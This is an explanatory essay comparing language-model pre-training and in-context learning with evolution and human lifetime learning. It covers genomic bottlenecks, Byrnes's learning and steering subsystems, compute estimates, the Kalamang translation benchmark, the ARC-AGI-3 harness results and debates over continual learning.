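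A simulated cheetah provided the best evidence for Zador's idea that a small genome favours general solutions. With ordinary training, the cheetah often earned its reward for moving forward by tumbling or sliding along on its back. The compressed version ran normally. When gravity was made 50% stronger, the compressed version adapted much faster than an uncompressed copy, which had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding.

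Real evolution couldn't use this procedure. The researchers updated the genomic network with weights that the large network had learned from experience, but an animal can't write what it has learned into its DNA. They also used calculus to find the direction of each improvement, whereas mutations are random. The experiment shows that a small genome can hold useful wiring, but natural selection might take far longer to find it.

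*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the genome has to grow as the task gets harder. A network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to say whether the most recent digits contained an odd or even number of ones. To handle one more digit, it added a copy of an existing module. With modules of 80 neurons, learning the connections to each new module directly meant training another 6,400 weights. When a small network, acting as the genome, generated those connections instead, the number of trained parameters hardly grew, even at 40 digits. When the modules were small, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than directly learned ones.

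This task suits reuse unusually well because each extra digit calls for almost the same operation. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most complex thought, also has a fairly uniform structure, and Zador mentions the long-standing idea that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit. If so, evolution could enlarge the cortex without adding much to the genome. But copying a circuit doesn't supply knowledge, and in Hamidi and colleagues' network some connections still had to be learned for each new module. Developers who build on a pre-trained model have no bottleneck, since they usually copy all of its weights.

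### Code, wiring and drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021) that evolution is more like engineers writing a learning algorithm than like training, and that the counterpart of training is a person's life. In his view, the genome contains roughly what AI developers put in their code: a network's structure, a rule for changing its connections, settings such as how large the changes should be, and the signals it should learn from.

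This avoids the capacity problem, because such code can be very short. Karpathy's nanochat, which covers every step of building a simple chatbot, is about 8,000 lines long, or a third of a megabyte at 40 characters a line. Patel notes that only 1 to 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, but even this is 7.5 to 15 megabytes, and some of the rest affects the brain by controlling when genes are active. Byrnes's comparison also agrees with Turing's, which matched evolution with the experimenter's choice of machine and education with what happened to that machine.

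Learning algorithms alone don't easily explain the zebra, but Byrnes doesn't think the whole brain learns from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the hippocampus, and can do little that is useful at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life. It runs innate reflexes and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem.

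It is still uncertain how blank the learning subsystem is. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place, and together they form a map of space. Zador notes that this map appears the first time young rats explore outside the nest, which suggests that evolution supplied more than a general learner, though rats still have to learn the locations on the map from experience. Zador also mentions that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them. Byrnes's division can explain this more easily than the rats' map, because the steering subsystem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which can detect faces and threats before the cortex has learned to.

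The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, argues that the training signals are evolution's most neglected contribution. A loss function is the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce, such as the −log₂ p of next-token prediction. Marblestone suspects that evolution created many complicated loss functions for different parts of the brain, and that they become active at different ages. He likened them to a curriculum written in code in his conversation with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel noted that this would also explain the small genome, since a reward function can be a single line and a thousand of them would take up little space.

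Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with an innate detector for one object moving another. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the infant can use the detector's output as a label for learning to recognise hands. If the infant also notices faces and assumes that people look towards their hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking, which helps it share attention with an adult. The genome would need to specify only the detector and a few assumptions, and the infant would get all its examples of hands from ordinary experience.

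Other desires are harder to build in. Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution gives people high-level desires. People care about what respected colleagues think of them, for example, but no gene can contain the concept of a colleague or know which neurons will come to represent it. Byrnes proposes a solution, which Marblestone explains with spiders:

1. The steering subsystem makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them.
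2. Another circuit learns to predict the flinch slightly in advance, using anything the cortex represents at that moment.
3. Seeing spiders and hearing about them activates the same concept in the cortex, so the circuit comes to use that concept in its predictions.
4. The words "there's a spider on your back" can now produce alarm, though the steering subsystem understands neither words nor spiders.

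Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including ones for laughter and for being about to cry. Shame in front of a colleague could work similarly. The proposal is clever because evolution has to specify only the primitive reaction and a circuit that learns to anticipate it.

A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues provides suggestive evidence for this picture. According to Asterisk, it found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. Marblestone takes this as a sign that much of evolution's detailed design is in these regions, because a circuit that doesn't depend on learning needs distinctive cells that can recognise each other. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hunger, which could require many kinds of cell even if none of them guided learning in the cortex.

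Songbirds are better evidence of an internal teacher. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the brain suppresses these error signals. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned and on its social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone accepts that the theory is far from proven in its details. Patel asked him how much of the genome each system uses, and he didn't know.

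### The man who couldn't decide

Sutskever's patient, whose brain damage left him without emotions and unable to choose his socks, seems to fit this account well. He sounds like the man Eslinger and Damasio described in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985). After brain tumour surgery, the man still did very well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt and could spend hours deciding where to eat. He could compare the restaurants well but had trouble choosing one.

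The case is weaker evidence about evolution than Sutskever suggested. The damage was to the man's frontal cortex, which is part of Byrnes's learning subsystem, so he may have lost a learned link between his thoughts and feelings rather than the innate feelings themselves. He was also an adult who had already learned most of what he knew, so his difficulties show that emotion helps people make decisions, but not that it had helped him learn.

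People injured in infancy are more informative. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities, but they behaved badly towards other people and didn't learn from punishment. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, whereas people injured as adults can usually still reason about such problems in the abstract. We would expect this if emotional signals help teach a child how to live with others. But the study describes only two people, and the damage may also have harmed other kinds of learning.

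If drives were evolution's main contribution, pre-training would be a poor counterpart, because engineers choose its loss function in advance and the function doesn't change as the model processes more text. A model may still learn from text which outcomes people value, as Sutskever thought possible. One way to test Marblestone's idea would be to train a network with richer signals and see whether it needed less data, but he would like to map the mouse brain first, because nobody knows what most of the signals are.

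### What survives of "crappy evolution"

When Patel raised the capacity objection, Karpathy largely accepted it. A few minutes earlier he had said that evolution must have some way of encoding the brain's weights in DNA. He now said that DNA obviously doesn't store them, but encodes learning algorithms that do some of the learning during life. He kept the comparison for practical reasons, since engineers know how to do pre-training and it brings a network to a point where other training can work.

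Patel then argued that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pre-training gives a model knowledge and, separately, builds internal procedures for solving problems and learning from the input. He had earlier likened both to what evolution provides, but now said a model doesn't need the knowledge. Amodei's view that pre-training falls between evolution and individual learning is based on the same ability to learn from the input.

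Karpathy thinks the knowledge models gain from pre-training can even do harm. While building nanochat, he wrote his own routine to synchronize eight processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard tool, because most code on the internet uses it. He would like to remove much of what models have memorized and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. Models have improved since then, so the anecdote may be out of date, but his distinction between knowledge and the cognitive core doesn't depend on it.

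Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on different documents for facts and for procedures. This gives him some support, but it doesn't show that anyone could remove the facts and leave the procedures intact. Following an argument requires knowing what its words mean, and noticing that a chemical explanation makes no sense requires knowing some chemistry, so it is hard to say which knowledge the core would have to include.

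Patel's version of the contrast is also too simple. A rat's fear of fox urine is knowledge about foxes, even if the rat can't use it for anything else. Evolution and pre-training both supply some knowledge and the means of acquiring more, but in very different proportions. A newborn zebra can run but knows no geography, whereas a pre-trained model can name the capital of Australia.

### Learning that dies with the learner

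Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a bad model for AI training because evolution consists of two loops. In the inner loop, the animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, together taking many billions of steps. When they die, nearly everything they learned is lost. The outer loop changes only the genome, a little in each generation. Zador describes the same two loops and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training artificial networks as "learning", because the training has to do what both loops do.

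Pope was responding to a worry about a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its developers' safety methods don't keep up with. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew explosively after a very long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes this growth to culture. Once people could teach their children, much of what each generation learned was no longer lost, and progress became enormously faster. Neural networks already keep what they learn, because training changes their weights directly and developers can copy those weights. He therefore sees no similar gain for AI to make by starting to keep what it learns.

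Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He wrote that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years, everyone would count this as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the rapid growth that did happen must be at least weak evidence against gradual progress. He also argued that AI systems that help with AI research, or gather their own training data, would be doing something very much like culture.

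Pope's answer relies on the principle that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. He thinks culture made the human explosion almost certain whether or not learning systems generally tend to make sudden jumps, so the explosion is almost no evidence that they do. This reasoning is sound if culture explains the explosion as completely as he believes. For anyone less sure of that, human history still carries some weight. His answer also does little to address Mowshowitz's point about AI systems that do research.

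The useful part of Pope's argument for pre-training is its comparison of what each process keeps. Gradient descent, which trains a network through small corrections, changes the network's connections directly, so it resembles learning within a lifetime more than it does natural selection, which can change the brain only through the genome. But what a model learns in context is lost when the input ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

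The text used for pre-training is a product of culture, and much of it records what people have learned over thousands of years. Evolution had no such record and worked only through the survival and reproduction of individuals. Pre-training's heavy use of data is therefore harder to justify by pointing to the amount of trial and error that evolution required.

### Counting operations

Comparisons of computing power lead to very different forecasts. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

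For a human lifetime, she assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. For evolution, she estimated the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them. Most of these animals were tiny, such as worms. About 10²¹ of them were alive at a time, each doing 10⁴ FLOP a second, which gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP a second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so evolution comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

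Developers of the largest models rarely say how much computation they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest public estimates for any training run. A large share of this went to reinforcement learning rather than pre-training. The biggest runs of 2026 have probably used more.

| Benchmark | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
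|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | one 500th |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | the same |
| A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained over long tasks | 10³³ | 2 million times |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |

Google's PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022, so a shortage of computation no longer explains why models need more data than people. The lifetime figure is uncertain because it depends on how many operations are needed to match a neuron. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Cotra relied on, gives a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At the top of that range, a lifetime would take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still less than Grok 4 used.

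It is hard to see any company reaching the evolution figure. The computation used in training runs has been growing about four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, getting from Grok 4 to 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 20 to 24 years, but money and electricity would run out long before then. Better algorithms could reduce the amount needed. Evolution relied on random mutations, while gradient descent computes how to improve every weight at once, so repeating evolution's results might take less computation than evolution did. However, Cotra's total counts only nervous systems, and repeating evolution in a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

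Cotra combined several comparisons, giving the lifetime figure a weight of 5% and evolution and the genome-sized model 10% each. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates of how much computation the methods of the time would need to train a network about as powerful as a brain. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to about 2040. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AI would use computation so differently from the brain or evolution that their totals are of very little use for estimating how much AI needs.

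That objection is strong against any single date taken from the table, but the choice of comparison still affects what to expect. If evolution's total is the right standard, human-level AI is probably many decades away. If pre-training is a substitute for evolution that takes far less compute, as Karpathy thinks, developers only have to do it once, and what matters is how quickly the model can learn afterward. If Byrnes is right, today's language models won't become generally intelligent however large they get, and the date depends on when somebody finds a better learning algorithm. Running that algorithm might take no more than a lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP. Finding it could take far more, since a million full-length attempts would use 10³⁰ FLOP, but researchers can test most ideas on a much smaller scale.

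## Learning in context as the counterpart of a person's learning

If pre-training plays part of the role of evolution, some other process in a language model should correspond to how a person learns over a lifetime. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei suggested that this process is in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Patel had asked why a system with a human-like ability to learn would need training environments built specially for Excel or a web browser.

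Amodei granted that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when no person ever sees that many. He explained that people get many of their priors from evolution. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a model starts with random weights. He therefore put both pre-training and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning. He put in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

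| People | Language models |
|---|---|
| Evolution | |
| | Pre-training and reinforcement learning |
| Long-term learning | |
| | In-context learning |
| Short-term learning | |
| Immediate reaction | |

Amodei said that the model's stages fall between the human ones, and that some kinds of human learning have no counterpart in a model. Pre-training starts from nothing, as evolution did, but it also stores particular facts, as a person does over the years. What a model learns in context is as temporary as short-term memory, but there can be far more of it. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Amodei compared in-context learning to learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and shorter.

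If learning in context is the counterpart of a person's learning, a fair comparison with people starts only once the model is trained, so the trillions of words it was trained on don't count. Drawing this parallel isn't evidence for it, though. The argument works only if a trained model learns unfamiliar things from its input about as readily as an educated person does.

### How predicting text can produce a learner

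In-context learning develops during pre-training, without anyone programming it, because much of the text sets up a pattern and then continues it. For example, a novelist invents a surname on page 3 and uses it again on page 90. The weights can't already contain the name, so the network can predict it on page 90 only by using page 3. Price lists, phrase books and answer keys also set up patterns and continue them. Finding and continuing a pattern in the input reduces the error on all of these documents, so the small corrections of pre-training gradually build machinery that does this. In the work that the BabyLM organisers cite, the machinery appeared only after billions of tokens.

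In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested that gradient descent produces this ability much as evolution produced the brain, and that learning in context then works by some other process. Karpathy wasn't sure the process was different. He thought the network's layers might run a small gradient descent of their own, and he recalled experiments on linear regression like those in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022).

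The argument depends on attention, the operation that lets a transformer (the design behind most current language models) use earlier parts of its input. At each position, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query. It compares the query with a key from each earlier position, then adds up values from those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. In the simplest version, linear attention, the weight is just the product of query and key.

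Now take Amodei's list of houses, with sizes xᵢ and prices yᵢ. Linear regression looks for a number w such that w times the size gives the price. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes it to

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where N is the number of houses and η sets the size of the step. The predicted price of a new house of size x is then

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A linear attention layer computes the same thing if the new house's size is the query, the old sizes are the keys and the old prices are the values. The layer gives the answer that a step of training would have given, without changing its own weights.

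Suppose a house of 1,000 square feet costs $200,000 and one of 2,000 square feet costs $400,000. With sizes in thousands of square feet and prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. A small step, with η = 0.1, gives w = 0.5 and an estimate of $75,000 for a 1,500-square-foot house, when the correct price is $300,000. A second layer can take another step, which raises the estimate to about $131,000. With η = 0.4, the first step would give the correct price. When the price also depends on things like age and number of bedrooms, one step of any size is rarely enough.

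Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems and compared it with one step of gradient descent. The two performed identically, even on inputs unlike those in training. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reports that several such layers together did better than plain gradient descent, and that other researchers have proved transformers can carry out more complex kinds of regression.

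It is less clear which method a trained transformer uses. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that predictions taken from every layer of a transformer improved from one layer to the next at a second-order rate, which is much faster than gradient descent. Roughly speaking, each step of a second-order method doubles the number of correct digits, while a step of gradient descent adds a fixed number at best.

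These networks were trained only on regression problems. The experiments are good evidence that a network with fixed weights can contain a learning algorithm, and that training on prediction can produce it. They provide much less evidence about how a large language model handles a contract or a poem. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* expresses doubt that plain attention is suited to learning general tasks in context, and Karpathy himself told Patel that nobody really knows how the process works.

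Small learning algorithms like these belong in Karpathy's "cognitive core", which leaves out most of the facts a model has memorised. Such a core would have to look things up, and models are fairly good at using what they find. In Karpathy's example, a model asked about a book tends to be roughly right when it answers from its weights, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its input. This works partly because the model already understands the ideas in the chapter. If it didn't, the text might not help much. Steven Byrnes's main objection to Amodei is about that situation.

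### Bits stored and bits learned

Patel gave Karpathy a numerical reason why models seem smarter with material in their input than with material from training. His example was Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token.

During use, the model keeps the keys and values it has computed for each token of its input, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each of 80 layers keeps 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, at 2 bytes apiece:

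80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits, per token. Patel concluded that the model takes in about 35 million times as much information per token from its input as from its training.

Both figures measure storage, and the larger one is a poor guide to learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes only 17 bits. The other 2.6 million bits can't be new information about the world, because the program calculates them from the text and the weights. It could delete the whole cache and rebuild it from the same two things, so the cache is more like a set of intermediate results than a memory of 2.6 million separate facts.

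A fairer comparison would count the information in the text, which is roughly 4 bits per token for English. Even if a model retained all the information in its input, that would be only about 50 times the 0.07 bits per token that its weights can hold. The 0.07 figure is also an average limit on storage rather than a measurement of learning. A model can store much more than that from a surprising sentence and almost nothing from the thousandth copy of a cookie notice. The limit also depends on model size, so a model with twice as many parameters could hold twice as much from the same text.

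Oxford Martin AIGI tries to estimate information gained instead of space used. It puts reinforcement learning on the longest chains of reasoning at under 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. But even a correct count of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Someone can memorise a page of a phone book without learning anything that helps with the next page, while a short rule of grammar applies to thousands of sentences.

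Patel's contrast explains why people find a model more dependable when the document is in its context. The model then has every word available, whereas training compressed those words together with trillions of others. But the contrast doesn't show that the model learns 35 million times better in context. To test that, someone has to give the model new material and see what it can do with it.

### A language from one book

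Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. A person who had learned the language from the same materials took the same test.

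Translations were scored from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. Those models could read only extracts from the book at a time. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 the full materials, about 250,000 tokens, in its input and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

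This fits Amodei's ladder well. A quarter of a million tokens is about 1/800 of the language Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. The learner and the model had both already learned other languages, and both used a book that would have been useless to a baby or to a network with random weights.

But the model may not have learned the language the way the book teaches it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) removed different parts of the book and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The models seem to have worked from the examples much as they do with a list of house prices. The newest model tested dates from 2024, so current models may get more out of the explanations.

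### Games without instructions

A language test draws on the skill models have practised most, handling text. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to let them rely much less on what they have practised. The player sees coloured grids and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games, and the designers tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves each level takes.

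The score depends on how a model's moves compare with those of people who finished the level, so 100% is harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Earlier in 2026, the games looked like a serious problem for Amodei's view. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI examined the second result in July and found that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes back its move. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

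OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, had it summarised (known as compaction) instead of cut off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests in September 2026 found that the harness had an even larger effect. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on non-public games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table's first column shows how much reasoning the testers allowed.

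| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, though press reports often compare them. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did so too. On the Standard harness, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

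The difference between the columns matters as much to Amodei's proposal as the improvement does, because the weights are identical in both. The model did better at the lowest setting with its earlier working available than at the highest setting without it. Its progress on a game therefore came largely from what had built up in its context, where Amodei says a model's equivalent of human learning takes place.

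Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because a model that eventually solved a level might still need far more exploration. Astra managed this partly by inventing a compact shorthand for each game, which it used in its notes to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order.

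The games don't test everything a person learns. Their rules are fixed, their goals are definite, and they are short compared with a job. The score counts only moves, so a model can do a great deal of calculation between them without lowering its score. Astra's training may also have included many similar puzzles, though people who have played games since childhood have had similar practice. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result makes Astra generally intelligent, but the result does make it hard to argue that models can't learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience.

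### When the weights stay fixed

People keep much of what they learn. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. After that, the model learns nothing lasting from its users. Karpathy compared a model's context to what a person accumulates during a day. He thinks that sleep then moves some of this into the brain's connections, and that models have no equivalent. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

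Byrnes thinks this is a much deeper limitation than forgetfulness. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from developing new knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world that later learning can build on. He argues that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert's brain has changed over those 20 years.

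In the discussion below the post, he proposes an experiment. Developers would train a model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, for the following reasons:

1. The subject is a web of connected ideas. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the sentence about matrices uses other new words.
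2. A model processes each token by passing it up through a fixed number of layers. Results from a high layer can't go back to a lower one, so the number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on top of each other.
3. When the model starts on the next token, the weights are the same as before, and the textbook is as hard to understand as it was the first time.
4. The model can write notes, but these become more text to read with the same weights. Byrnes regards them as an extension of the textbook.

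A student with the same books would also be lost at first. But after some weeks she could read a page that had made no sense to her before, because her brain had changed.

One commenter accepted that current models would fail but disputed the third and fourth steps. The commenter argued that when a model writes down an explanation and reads it back, a result from its highest layers returns to its lowest layers, so the number of layers doesn't limit reasoning in text. If the explanation is good, the early layers can form a useful representation of "matrix" and keep it in the cache, where the model can use it for later tokens much as it uses the weights. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing notes that work like this. Byrnes replied that the textbook probably contains such an explanation already.

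Nobody has run the experiment, and the tests above don't settle the matter. A grammar of Kalamang describes a new language in familiar terms such as "noun" and "verb". The ARC games use basic ideas about objects and space that Astra already had. Astra's shorthand is some evidence that a model can write notes that help it later, even with fixed weights, but a shorthand for one puzzle is far simpler than a new branch of mathematics.

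The argument is also hard to test with ordinary work. Byrnes estimates that a model's training includes about 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person 100 years of nonstop reading. He believes that anyone who had read it all could complete an eight-hour programming task by recombining what they knew, without learning anything. He may be right, but this reasoning means that success at programming can hardly ever count against his argument, so a test has to involve ideas that are missing from the training text.

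Patel complained to Amodei that his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, but a model can't learn this way. It might do a "seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, Patel said, but he has no lasting way to help it improve. Amodei replied that a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can just read it. Patel pointed out that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down.

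Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that one way would be to make contexts longer, which he called an engineering problem. It is quite a big one, because the cache for 10 million tokens would take up 3.3 terabytes at the Llama 3 rate. The cache becomes larger than the model's 140 gigabytes of weights at about 430,000 tokens. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) cites this kind of growth as a reason to move what a model learns into its weights, though Baseten sells services for running specialised models and so has an interest in that conclusion. Newer designs need less memory per token.

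Keeping notes in files takes fewer resources. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at deciding what to write and when to use it. But models can misuse notes. In the essay's example, Kimi K2.5 always mentioned an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

Other methods do change weights. Karpathy suggested giving each user a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the model. In February 2026, Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which a second network reads a document and produces such weights at once, without further training. When a reader cited this to Byrnes as a sign of progress, he thought it was clever but not what he means by continual learning, because it doesn't let a system keep building new knowledge on top of old.

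Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still mostly treated it as a matter of managing context. Managing context might be enough for Patel's video clips, but it would not satisfy Byrnes.

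### The cost of each added skill

Patel has another objection, which applies even if pre-training does everything for a model that evolution did for people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn one more programming language. A trained model should be in the same position, but developers still pay large numbers of experts to supply examples for each skill. He asked Amodei why anyone builds environments to teach a model to use Slack if it can learn as it works.

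Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, trained on roughly a billion words, mostly fiction, and improvement on that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. General abilities, such as continuing the list of house prices, began to appear only with GPT-2, which trained on a wide range of web pages. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. On this view, an environment for Slack, like any one web page in GPT-2's training data, is there to add breadth rather than to teach the model that particular task or page.

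The history is encouraging, but the analogy could fail. Web pages were plentiful and almost free, while experts have to build each environment, so a broad set of environments costs far more than a broad set of web pages. The studies of transfer after reinforcement learning also had mixed results.

*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, another short reply to Patel's essay, accepts his figure but says it describes "the wrong loop". It argues that training is the outer loop, which produces a learner, and that Patel should compare a person with that learner's performance in the inner loop. A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole*, a Hacker News thread on the same essay, says that models can pick up new programming languages from a few examples in their input, but that the mechanism is crude and gets worse as the input grows.

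Comparing learning in context to a person's learning answers the objection that models can't learn from little data, and the results on Kalamang and the ARC games support this answer. The comparison is less convincing for skills that take months to develop, which models can't yet learn in context as well as a person can. If they could, developers would have much less reason to buy so many examples.

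Companies would still have some reason to spend money on training data even if models learned well in context. A model that learns a language from 250,000 tokens of reference material needs that material in its input every time it uses the language. If a million people want translations, it may be cheaper to train the skill into the weights once, even by a very wasteful method. Companies' spending on training data is therefore weaker evidence against in-context learning than Patel suggests.

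### One education for everyone

Patel himself doubts that wasteful training is much of an obstacle to making money. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take longer than a lifetime and the graduate could work on only one project at a time. A model can get through the same material in one training run, and its developer can then run as many copies as customers will pay for.

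Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model one office skill. That is far more than it costs to train an employee, but spread over a billion sessions it comes to one cent each. Human education has to be efficient because each person has to be taught separately. Amodei similarly expects broad training and in-context learning to be enough to generate trillions of dollars a year in revenue, whether or not anyone solves continual learning.

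The calculation works best for tasks that many people need done in much the same way. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems too far from the training data to prepare for, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. As he understands it, AI companies plan to automate their own research first and have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. Until something like that succeeds, the argument is hard to apply to his video editors, because what they know about his taste is useful to only one customer, so the cost of teaching it can't be spread over a billion sessions.

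## Would a brain-sized model need as little data as a person?

Larger language models usually reduce their prediction error more per token than smaller ones do, and the brain is probably larger than any of them. People might therefore need little data because their brains are so large. Patel considers this objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, models would need to grow only twentyfold to match the brain's size.

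Brains and models may differ in this way because they face different limits. A company can usually get more text, but every extra parameter requires more computation. An animal can't live several lifetimes to collect more experience, so natural selection might favour a brain that seems far too large for the amount of data it gets.

### Synapses and parameters

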